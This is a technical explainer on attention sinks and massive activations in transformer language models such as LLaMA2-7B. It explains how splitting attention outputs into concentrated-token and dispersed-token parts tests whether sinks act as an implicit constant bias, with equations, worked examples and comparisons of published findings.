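# Splitting attention outputs into concentrated-token and dispersed-token parts to find implicit bias terms

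## What does attention add to each token?

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text, and nearly all of them use the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer moves information from one word to another through attention. Each attention unit, or head, takes a weighted average of vectors from the text so far and adds the result to the vector of the current word. In most language models, a large share of the weight goes to one or two words or punctuation marks with hardly any meaning, usually the first item in the text. Researchers separated what those few items add from what everything else adds and found, first in LLaMA2-7B, that their part is nearly the same vector at every point in the text. It acts like a constant built into the architecture, although nobody put one there.

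### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, each vector has several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's first hidden state, and a stack of blocks revises it. Attention blocks, which bring in information from other positions, alternate with feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately. One attention block and one feed-forward block make a layer, and LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers.

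Every block works by addition. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for Llama-type models as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where $H_i$ holds the hidden states of all tokens on entry to block $i$, and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. A block cannot overwrite a hidden state; it can only add a vector to it. The running total, meaning the embedding plus the output of every block so far, is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Whatever one block adds stays there until a later block cancels it. So there is a concrete answer to the question of what attention does to a token: it adds a vector, and one can take that vector out and look at it.

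RMSNorm brings the hidden state to a standard size before the block reads it. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} x_m^2}}\; g_j$$

The denominator is the root mean square of the entries, and $g_j$ is a learned gain. If $x$ grows tenfold, so does the denominator, and the output stays put. With all gains at 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both come out as roughly (0.85, 1.13). The block therefore receives the direction of a hidden state and loses its length. RMSNorm acts only on the copy that the block reads, however. The residual stream keeps its own scale, so a very large entry can survive in it for dozens of blocks. (Vaswani and colleagues normalized after the addition. Llama and most other current models normalize before it.)

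### One head, step by step

Several heads run side by side in an attention block. Each has its own three learned matrices, which turn the normalized hidden state $x_i$ of token $i$ into a query, a key and a value vector:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The names come from looking things up in a database. The head compares the query of one position with the keys of the tokens it can reach, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value vector the position receives. The measure of the match between position $t$ and token $i$ is a score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d$:

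$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that very large scores would make the gradients through the next step nearly zero, which would slow learning.

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The causal mask therefore sets position $t$'s attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity. The first position can then attend only to itself, the second to the first two tokens, and so on. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

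Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, the shares that position $t$ gives to each token up to and including itself:

$$p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

If a position can reach three tokens, with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded). Subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights always sum to 1, whatever the scores, so a head cannot lower its total weight even when no key in the text matches the query well.

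The output of the head at position $t$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Each term of this sum is a value update, a token's value vector multiplied by the attention weight it receives. One step remains, since the head works in a smaller space than the residual stream. The block joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. This amounts to giving every head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. In the form that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use, the vector that the attention block adds to the hidden state at position $t$ is

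$$a_t = \sum_{h} \sum_{i \le t} p^{(h)}_{t,i}\, v^{(h)}_i\, W_O^{(h)}$$

with $h$ running over the heads. Once softmax has fixed the weights, everything that follows is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. One can therefore sort the terms into any groups one likes, and the groups will still add up exactly to what the block produced. Elhage and colleagues drew another lesson from this form, which is that a head does two separable jobs. Queries and keys settle which tokens it reads from, while the value matrix and the output projection settle what it carries over.

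### What a bias is

The simplest layer of a neural network computes $y = Wx + b$. The term $Wx$ changes with the input $x$, but the bias $b$ is fixed after training, so the layer adds the same vector for every input.

Some transformers have biases inside attention, for instance in the value vectors, so that $v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$. Such a bias passes through the head untouched. Since the weights sum to 1,

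$$\sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\,(x_i W_V + b_V) = \sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, x_i W_V + b_V$$

and $b_V$ arrives in full however the head spreads its weight. The attention equations of the Llama models contain no such term. If the attention output of LLaMA2-7B nevertheless has a constant in it, that constant has to come from the value vectors of actual tokens.

### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues came upon the phenomenon while trying to run chatbots on endless text (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). Storing the keys and values of all past tokens takes a lot of memory, so they tried keeping only the most recent ones. When they ran LLaMA2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and kept the latest 1,024, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing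 those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so it hardly mattered what they were.

Xiao and colleagues explained the collapse by examining attention patterns. In LLaMA2-7B, averaged over 256 short sentences, heads in all layers above the bottom two attended heavily to the first token. They used the term attention sink for a token that receives a large attention weight from most positions regardless of its meaning. They attributed sinks to softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one. Any surplus weight must therefore go to some token, and every later position can attend to the first one. Removing that token removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which changes all the other weights. This explanation is plausible and widely repeated, but the experiment with line breaks shows only that position matters more than meaning, not what the surplus weight is for.

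Before this pattern was called an attention sink, studies from 2019 called it "null attention" or a "no-op", a state in which a head adds almost nothing to a position. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, found reports of sinks in language, vision and multimodal models. It defines a sink as a token that receives heavy attention weight despite carrying little information.

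Sinks are common. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the start marker, a special token placed before the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that a special marker is not always needed, but models differ. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the share of heads that give the first position a weight above 0.3. With the start marker in place, the share was 94% in Llama 3.1 8B and 87% in Mistral 7B. When an ordinary word stood first instead, it was still 89% in the Llama model but fell to 2% in Mistral. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Mistral's attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, so the first position drops out of view, and the model relies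 on the marker's embedding.

Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that has two modes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to that apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, so it works something like an if-else statement. The value vectors fit this reading, since the apostrophe has the longest of any token in the example and the start marker has the shortest. In its default mode, the head therefore puts most of its weight on a token that adds very little.

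### Massive activations

An activation is a single number in a hidden state. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median magnitude is about 0.2, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 in the same hidden state. The paper calls an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state are massive. They occur at two fixed positions in a token's vector (entries 1415 and 2533), on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30.

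In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appear only on the first token, whereas in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear on punctuation and on words like "and" and "of". They mark the attention sinks. From layer 3 onwards, most of the attention in LLaMA2-7B goes to the two tokens that carry them, so the first token is not this model's only sink. Massive activations and sinks need not occur together, though. In their training experiments, Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one separately without making the model worse at language modelling.

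### A large weight can add very little

A token with a large attention weight can still add little to a head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) writes that output as a sum in which each term is an attention weight times a transformed vector, and points out that earlier studies looked at the weights and ignored the vectors. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2.

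Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Previous work had found that BERT gives very large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages of text. When Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector instead, these tokens generally contributed little. Heads that gave the separator more weight tended to be those in which its vector was shorter before weighting, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supported a 2019 suggestion by Clark and colleagues that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. It also explained their observation that changing the weights on the separator had little effect on the model's predictions.

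The length of a value update doesn't capture its direction, which matters because two updates of equal length reinforce each other if they point the same way and cancel if they point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how far each update extends along the direction of the final output. In both of the randomly chosen Llama 3.1 8B heads they plot, the first token receives a large share of the attention weight but contributes very little by this measure.

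Sinks may still matter even if the vectors they contribute are short. If a head adds the same short vector at every position in every text, that vector acts as a bias term, like $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, and later blocks can come to depend on it. Attention weights and vector lengths don't show whether the vector is the same each time. Testing this requires summing the value updates of the heavily attended tokens separately from those of all the other tokens and comparing the results across positions.

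## How is the attention sum split, and when is one part a bias?

Since a head's output is a sum of value updates, one can sort the updates into two groups and add up each group separately. Sun and colleagues did this in their work on massive activations. They put the few tokens that receive most of the attention weight into a set $C$, the concentrated set, and wrote the output at position $t$ as

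$$o_t = \sum_{i \in C} p_{t,i}\, v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin C} p_{t,i}\, v_i$$

where both sums run only over tokens that position $t$ can reach. The sum over $C$ is the concentrated part of the output, and the sum over all other tokens is the dispersed part. Since the equation holds for any set $C$, even one drawn at random, it can't show by itself that either part is a bias. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, apply the same split to a model that takes in video, audio and text, and describe the concentrated part as a shared bias added uniformly to every token's output. That may be roughly true of the model, but it doesn't follow from the equation, because the weights $p_{t,i}$ depend on the position $t$.

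### From one head to a whole layer

To split one head's output, we run the model on a text and record the head's attention weights and value vectors. At each query position, we multiply the value vector of each token in the chosen set $C$ by the weight the position gives that token, then add the products to get the concentrated part. We subtract this from the head's output to get the dispersed part, which avoids adding up hundreds of small updates.

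A layer takes one more step, because its heads don't share a coordinate system. In LLaMA2-7B, each of the 32 heads in a layer works with vectors of 128 numbers, and the fifth number in one head has nothing to do with the fifth number in another. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers. Before adding across heads, one therefore multiplies each head's part by that head's own slice of the output projection, $W_O^{(h)}$. For the layer,

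$$a_t = \sum_h \Big(\sum_{i \in C_h} p^{(h)}_{t,i} v^{(h)}_i\Big) W_O^{(h)} \;+\; \sum_h \Big(\sum_{i \notin C_h} p^{(h)}_{t,i} v^{(h)}_i\Big) W_O^{(h)}$$

The set carries the index $h$ because different heads may concentrate on different tokens.

Sun and colleagues apply the split before the output projection. A contribution that is constant before the projection is also constant after it, because the projection matrix is the same for every input. The reverse isn't always true, because variations in the concentrated parts of two heads can cancel when those parts are projected and added. A layer's concentrated part can therefore vary less than that of any of its heads.

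### Strength and direction

The concentrated part can vary for two reasons. A position may give more or less weight to $C$ as a whole, or it may divide that weight differently among the members. To separate the two, define the concentrated weight and the weighted means of the values inside and outside $C$:

$$\alpha_t = \sum_{i \in C} p_{t,i}, \qquad m_t = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\sum_{i \in C} p_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad u_t = \frac{1}{1-\alpha_t}\sum_{i \notin C} p_{t,i}\, v_i$$

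The output then becomes

$$o_t = \alpha_t\, m_t + (1-\alpha_t)\, u_t$$

If a position gives 0.6 of its attention weight to the first token and 0.3 to a full stop, and $C$ consists of these two tokens, then $\alpha_t$ is 0.9. The mean $m_t$ is two thirds of the first token's value vector plus one third of the full stop's.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, use this form with the first token as the only member of $C$. They then drop the term $\alpha_t m_t$, because the first token's value vector is close to zero in the models they examine. This leaves $(1-\alpha_t)\,u_t$, so attention to the sink scales down the contribution of the other tokens. If the sink's value vector were exactly zero, the concentrated part would be zero everywhere, and so only trivially constant. Whether it acts as a bias is only worth asking when the vector is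 short but not negligible.

For the concentrated part to be a constant bias, the product $\alpha_t m_t$ must be the same at all positions and in all texts. In practice, this requires both factors to be steady, because nothing in the arithmetic makes a longer $m_t$ exactly offset a smaller $\alpha_t$. If $m_t$ is steady and $\alpha_t$ is not, the head adds a fixed direction with a varying strength. Unlike the $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, this contribution carries information about the query to later blocks, because the vector's length depends on how much weight the position gave to $C$.

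With a single sink, the mean $m_t$ is the sink's value vector $v_s$. The model computes this vector once per text in each head, and the causal mask prevents later tokens from altering it. Half of the condition therefore holds automatically within a text, because the sink's contribution must point the same way at every position. We still have to check whether $\alpha_t$ stays steady and whether $v_s$ is the same in other texts. With two sinks, $m_t$ lies on the line between their value vectors, and it stays in one place only if every position divides its weight between them in the same ratio or if the two vectors are nearly equal.

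The steadiness of $\alpha_t$ is less automatic than it may seem. For a single sink with score $s_{t,s}$, softmax gives

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{t,s} - L_t)}}, \qquad L_t = \log \sum_{i \le t,\; i \ne s} e^{s_{t,i}}$$

which is the form that Fu and colleagues derive to show that the sink acts like a sigmoid gate. The concentrated weight depends on the gap between the sink's score and the pooled score $L_t$ of all other tokens, and the pool grows with the text. Suppose that the first token always scores 4 and every other token 0. The sink then receives a weight of 0.98 at the second position, 0.85 at the eleventh and 0.35 at the hundred-and-first. Real scores are not flat like this, and a trained head can make up for the crowding by scoring most ordinary tokens far below the sink. But a steady $\alpha_t$ is then something the model has learned, and softmax alone doesn't supply it.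 Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify the changing number of terms in the softmax denominator as one of two routes by which a token's absolute position affects attention. In the three models they tested, the traces of absolute position were by far the strongest at the first five positions and small beyond the first 25. That is a reason to distrust constancy measured on very short prompts, and also to distrust a failure of constancy measured there.

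A very strong sink's contribution can vary only slightly between positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which studies image transformers, defines a sink as a token that receives a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every query. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, all values of $\alpha_t$ lie between 0.9 and 1, so the contributions at any two positions differ by at most a tenth of the length of $v_s$.

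Their analysis also gives a way to see what the variation does. Take the spread of the hidden states, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Adding an identical vector to every token shifts them all together and leaves the spread unchanged. If the strength varies, the sink's contribution adds a term

$$\|v_s\|^2 \,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)$$

to the spread, along with a cross term that depends on how the strength lines up with the hidden states already there. A short sink vector therefore does little harm to constancy in absolute terms even when its weight swings widely. Fesser and colleagues use a further diagnostic, the rank of the attention update. If one sink dominates, the update at every position is roughly a multiple of $v_s$, and the matrix that stacks these updates has a rank of about one. This is good evidence of a shared direction. It is not evidence of a constant,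 because multiples of 0.5 and 0.9 give a rank-one matrix just as well as two multiples of 0.9.

### Three positions worked through

In this example, one head has two-dimensional vectors and a single sink whose value is $v_s = (-0.4, 0.6)$. At positions 5, 6 and 7 of a text, the head's attention weights on the sink are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, and the means of the other values are $(2, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 0)$.

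| Position | $\alpha_t$ | Concentrated part | $u_t$ | Dispersed part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | (−0.36, 0.54) | (2, 1) | (0.20, 0.10) | (−0.16, 0.64) |
| 6 | 0.85 | (−0.34, 0.51) | (1, 3) | (0.15, 0.45) | (−0.19, 0.96) |
| 7 | 0.50 | (−0.20, 0.30) | (3, 0) | (1.50, 0.00) | (1.30, 0.30) |

The concentrated parts at positions 5 and 6 differ by only (0.02, 0.03), or about 6% of their length, so replacing both with the constant (−0.35, 0.525) would hardly change the output at those positions. The same constant would not work at position 7, where the concentrated part points in the same direction but is little more than half as long as at position 5.

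Weight that leaves the sink must go to other tokens, so $\alpha_t$ falls where the head draws more on the rest of the text. The dispersed part has length 1.5 at position 7, compared with 0.22 at position 5. Any head that switches on and off, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, will produce rows like the one at position 7. If the sampled positions miss those rows, the head will appear to add a constant.

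### The same sum, cut differently

Sun and colleagues' split is one of infinitely many. Because the attention weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\, v_i = c + \sum_{i \le t} p_{t,i}\,(v_i - c)$$

for any vector $c$ whatever. One could choose $c = (100, 100)$ and announce that attention adds (100, 100) to every token, with the remaining terms making up the difference. So the bare statement that the output "contains a constant" is empty.

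Some choices of $c$ are more natural than others. With a single sink, setting $c = v_s$ makes the sink's own term vanish and gives

$$o_t = v_s + (1-\alpha_t)(u_t - v_s)$$

At position 7 this is (−0.4, 0.6) + 0.5 × (3.4, −0.6) = (1.30, 0.30), as in the table. The constant is now the whole of $v_s$, and it is exactly the same at all three positions whatever the weight. The variation in strength is now in the other term, where it scales the difference between what the head reads elsewhere and what it reads from the sink.

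Both forms are exact, but they use different baselines. In the token split, the concentrated part is what the output would lose if the value vectors in $C$ were set to zero and the attention weights were left unchanged. The shifted form measures departures from a head that puts all its weight on the sink. The two forms give similar results for a head that nearly always attends to its sink. For a head that attends elsewhere half the time, the token split gives a contribution that varies between positions, while the shifted form gives a constant one. The token split has the advantage of assigning each value update to the token it came from. It also makes it possible to test whether the contribution is constant, whereas the shifted form guarantees this within a text. Anyone claiming an implicit bias should therefore state the baseline.

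An explicit bias $b_V$ on the value vectors always reaches the head's output in full, whatever the head attends to. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. They also prove that a bias $b_K$ on the keys has no effect, because it adds the same amount, $q_t \cdot b_K$, to all of a position's scores (before scaling), which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

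They checked this on RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing all key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 left its accuracy at 96.4%. Doing the same to the value biases reduced it to 49.1%, about chance. The drop confirms that value biases affect the output, but it doesn't show how useful the trained ones were, because random numbers of that size would disrupt most networks.

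Splitting by tokens handles such a bias badly because it divides a constant into two varying terms. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a value bias $b_V$ in every head, as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes. The concentrated part therefore includes $\alpha_t b_V$ and the dispersed part includes $(1-\alpha_t) b_V$. These terms always add up to $b_V$, but each changes with $\alpha_t$. Choosing $c = b_V$ avoids this by subtracting the value bias from all value vectors before the split and counting it separately. LLaMA2-7B has no value bias to subtract.

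All of this rests on weights that sum to 1, which some newer models no longer have. Fu and colleagues describe two designs. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has a learned number in the softmax denominator that takes up weight but has no value vector, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. If $P_t$ is what remains of the total weight after either step, the identity becomes

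$$\sum_{i \le t} \tilde p_{t,i}\, v_i = P_t\, c + \sum_{i \le t} \tilde p_{t,i}\,(v_i - c)$$

with $\tilde p_{t,i}$ for the effective weights. Even an explicit value bias would then reach the output as $P_t b_V$, a fixed direction with a varying strength.

### Which tokens belong in the concentrated set

Sun and colleagues put a token in $C$ if its hidden state carries a massive activation. When LLaMA2-7B reads "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ consists of "Summer" and the first full stop. Every head in a layer has the same $C$. Because the rule doesn't use attention weights, it is an empirical finding that the tokens in $C$ receive most of the attention. If $C$ were chosen by weight, this would be true by definition. The rule doesn't help in layers before massive activations appear, or in models that have attention sinks without massive activations.

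Small changes to such a rule can greatly change which tokens it flags. Yoo and colleagues compared the rule of Sun and colleagues with a variant from work on vision-language models, which uses only a few fixed entries of the hidden state and flags a token if any of them exceeds 20 after division by the root mean square. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Alibaba's model for video, audio and text, the original rule typically picked out one dominant token per layer. The variant flagged more and more tokens with depth, until most of the input counted as a sink. When the prompt asked whether a helicopter was visible, the flagged tokens included parts of the image that showed it. With such a $C$, the concentrated part contains most of the content of the text, so testing whether it is constant makes no sense.

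Other researchers choose by weight, head by head. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* computes the average weight that token $j$ receives from the positions that can reach it, in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\bar p_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{t=j}^{T} p_{t,j}$$

The token counts as a sink in that head if $\bar p_j$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. The model's score for a token is the share of its heads in which that token is a sink. For the first token of ordinary text, the score is 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Dividing by $T-j+1$ makes early and late tokens comparable, since fewer positions can attend to a late token. The score falls as texts get longer, and more steeply at stricter thresholds. The paper uses 0.3 because it is strict without being too sensitive to length, and fixes $T$ at 64 for comparisons, but notes that there is no principled way to find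 the best threshold. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) sensibly reports the metric at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

Averaging makes this metric less useful for finding a bias. An average of 0.4 can come from a head that gives the token 0.4 of its attention at every position, or from one that gives it all of its attention at four positions in ten and none at the rest. The first head has a constant $\alpha_t$, while the second has an $\alpha_t$ that varies about as much as that average allows. The stricter definition in Fesser and colleagues sets a minimum for every query, which excludes the second kind of head.

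The survey by Su and colleagues gives another threshold rule, under which a token is a sink if the total weight it receives from all positions exceeds $\tau$ times the mean total across tokens. The survey mentions 1,000 as a value for $\tau$. In a single head, each of the $L$ positions has attention weights that sum to 1, so the mean total is always 1 and no token can receive more than $L$. With $\tau$ at 1,000, no token can therefore qualify unless the text has more than 1,000 tokens, however concentrated the attention is. The rule also favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them.

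In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) select the $N$ tokens with the largest weights separately for each query and head. They found that the value updates of these tokens are easier to tell apart from the others than those of a random selection of the same size, but that including the sink makes the group less distinct. A set that changes from query to query is a poor choice for testing whether the concentrated part is constant. Only the attention sink is a candidate for a bias, but $C$ would also include any other token that the head attends to strongly at that position. The content of those tokens makes the concentrated part vary even if the sink adds the same vector every time.

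Cunningham and Muça Cirone needed to keep sinks out of an experiment on the importance of words, so they identified sinks by a cosine above 0.95 with the start marker. That served their purpose, but it would be a risky way to choose $C$ here. Tokens picked for their similarity to the start marker are likely to have similar value vectors, so the rule itself would create some of the constancy we want to measure.

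The rules can disagree completely. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also tested texts made of one repeated token. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 92% to zero, because all copies end up with the same hidden state and massive activations, so the attention weight spreads out over them. The massive-activation rule then puts the entire text in $C$ and leaves the dispersed part empty, while the 0.3 rule excludes the first token from $C$. The disagreements are milder on ordinary text. For example, a full stop with massive activations that receives a fifth of the weight in some head belongs to $C$ under the massive-activation rule but not under the 0.3 rule.

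### How the mask changes the set along the text

Whatever the rule, the causal mask lets each position attend only to members of $C$ at or before it. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the words "is" and "warm" can attend to only one member of $C$, "Summer", while positions from the first full stop onwards can attend to both. The mean $m_t$ therefore equals the value vector of "Summer" for the first three tokens and then moves towards that of the full stop. At the first position, "Summer" can attend only to itself, so $\alpha_1$ is 1 and the concentrated part is the entire output.

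Including positions before both sinks have appeared makes the contribution look less constant than it later becomes. Sun and colleagues leave these positions out when they compare several prompts. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim to a bias that holds once both sinks have appeared, which may be dozens of tokens into a text that opens with a long sentence.

A sliding window, like the one in Mistral 7B, instead removes tokens from $C$. Once the text outgrows the window, the first token drops out of $C$, and another may take its place. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined heavily attended image patches in several vision-language models, which read images and text together. In model families with full attention, these patches have very short value vectors that point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's. Removing their contribution barely changed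 the direction of the head's output, with a cosine of at least 0.98 between the outputs before and after. In the sliding-window layers of Google's Gemma-4, which cannot reach the text sink, the heavily attended patches have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution lowered the cosine to between 0.02 and 0.67. These cosines show that two sets chosen by the same attention pattern can affect the output very differently, but they don't measure how constant each set's contribution is.

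### Measuring constancy

The most common measure is the cosine between the contributions at two positions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, regardless of length. The three concentrated parts in the table all have a cosine of exactly 1 with one another, although one is little more than half as long as the longest. Cosine therefore tests whether $m_t$ keeps its direction and can't detect a change in $\alpha_t$. For a single sink within one text, the cosine is always 1, so it can't show whether the contribution is constant.

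A measure that responds to both is the share of variance left after subtracting the mean. With $c_t$ for the concentrated part at position $t$ and $\bar c$ for its mean over positions,

$$R = \frac{\sum_t \|c_t - \bar c\|^2}{\sum_t \|c_t\|^2}$$

$R$ is 0 when the contribution is the same everywhere, and 1 when the contributions average to zero, so a constant captures none of them. In the worked example, the mean concentrated part is (−0.30, 0.45) and its $R$ is 5.3%, compared with 51% for the dispersed part. Without position 7, the concentrated part's $R$ would be 0.08%. For a single sink within a text, the value vector cancels out and $R$ reduces to the variance of $\alpha_t$ divided by the mean of $\alpha_t^2$.

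This head's contribution nearly halves at one position in three, yet $R$ is only 5.3% because it is built from squares. Its square root, 23%, gives a fairer impression, since it is the typical deviation as a fraction of the typical length. It also helps to report the lowest value of $\alpha_t$ alongside $R$, because a head that rarely attends to anything but its sink can have a tiny $R$ even if $\alpha_t$ drops almost to zero at the few positions where it attends elsewhere.

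Constancy within a text and constancy across texts are separate matters, and $R$ divides neatly between them. With $c_{x,t}$ for the contribution at position $t$ of text $x$, $\bar c_x$ for the mean within that text, $n_x$ for its number of positions and $\bar c$ for the overall mean,

$$\sum_{x,t} \|c_{x,t} - \bar c\|^2 = \sum_{x,t} \|c_{x,t} - \bar c_x\|^2 + \sum_x n_x \|\bar c_x - \bar c\|^2$$

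Suppose a head always gives its sink a weight of 0.9, and the sink's value is (−0.4, 0.6) in one text and (0.4, 0.6) in another of the same length. The sink's contribution is constant within each text, but $R$ over both texts is 31%, entirely because the contribution differs between them. No fixed parameter could replace the sink's contribution in a head like this, because the constant it adds changes from one text to the next.

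Fesser and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer that behaves this way. Its task was to pick out one token in each input and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The model learned to do this with a sink, where most positions attend to the chosen token and the update has a rank of about one. A test within a single input would find a nearly constant contribution, but that contribution carries the input's content. When Fesser and colleagues swapped in the corresponding value from another example, that example's content was transferred to the output.

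The equivalent check in language models is to compare texts that begin differently. Ruscio and colleagues ran 64 Wikipedia passages through three models. They measured how similar each head's output was across passages at the position 64 tokens after the first, and ranked the heads by the attention weight this position gives to the first token.

| Model | Start marker | Mean cosine, top tenth of heads | Mean cosine, bottom tenth |
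|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | yes | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | no | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the two models that place the same marker before every text, the heads with the strongest sinks have by far the steadiest output. In the Qwen model, where the first token is whatever word the passage begins with, they have no such advantage. But Ruscio and colleagues measured each head's whole output, so the dispersed part lowers these cosines, and the concentrated part alone would presumably score higher. They also measured only one position per passage, so the results don't show how the strength changes along the text. The comparison still shows that the choice of texts matters a great deal, because a test set in which every text opens with the same marker can't show whether a head's output changes with the first token.

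Averaging over heads can hide variation that these measures would pick up. Sun and colleagues' main plots of attention in LLaMA2-7B average scores over all 32 heads of a layer. If 31 heads give the sinks a steady weight of 0.90 and one head switches between 0.95 and 0.05, the average moves only from 0.90 to 0.87. The switching head may be the one that matters for the task. Heads do differ this much in at least one image model, DINOv2-L, where Fesser and colleagues found that some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of inputs and others never had one.

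Averaging scores instead of weights also introduces distortion, because softmax is not linear. For example, suppose two heads each split their attention between a sink and one other token. The sink's score is 8 higher than the other token's in one head and 2 lower in the other. The weights on the sink are 0.9997 and 0.12, which average 0.56. The averaged scores put the sink ahead by 3, which would correspond to a weight of 0.95. A plot of averaged scores can therefore suggest a strong sink in a layer where half the heads put little weight on it.

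Adding the projected parts of all heads differs from averaging their weights, and it is legitimate because the next block receives only that sum. Variation that cancels in the sum doesn't affect the rest of the network. But heads with long projected vectors dominate $R$ for the layer, and a head with short ones can switch on and off without changing $R$ much. $R$ for the summed layer therefore shows whether the network receives a nearly constant vector from its sinks, but finding which heads, if any, supply one requires computing $R$ for each head separately.

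## What did the split show in LLaMA2-7B?

Sun and colleagues introduced the split in 2024 and tried it on LLaMA2-7B with a prompt of two short sentences. They plotted the concentrated part of the attention output, and it looked nearly the same from one position to the next. Plots for four more prompts looked alike too. The claim that attention contains an implicit bias comes from these plots. The paper's stronger, quantitative experiments test the massive activations in the hidden states, not the concentrated part itself.

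### Which tokens take the weight

Sun and colleagues studied massive activations before they turned to attention. They ran each model on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and recorded the hidden states after every layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, so layer 3 is the first whose attention block receives them. If massive activations are related to attention sinks, the attention pattern should change at layer 3.

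This comparison plots attention scores before softmax, averaged over the heads of each layer, for a prompt from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. From layer 3 onwards, attention concentrates sharply on the two tokens with massive activations, and the pattern is still present in layer 31. Many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, whereas scores for the keys of these two tokens are slightly positive. Slightly positive scores are enough because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. For example, if two tokens score 1 and fifty others score −5, the two together receive 94% of the weight.

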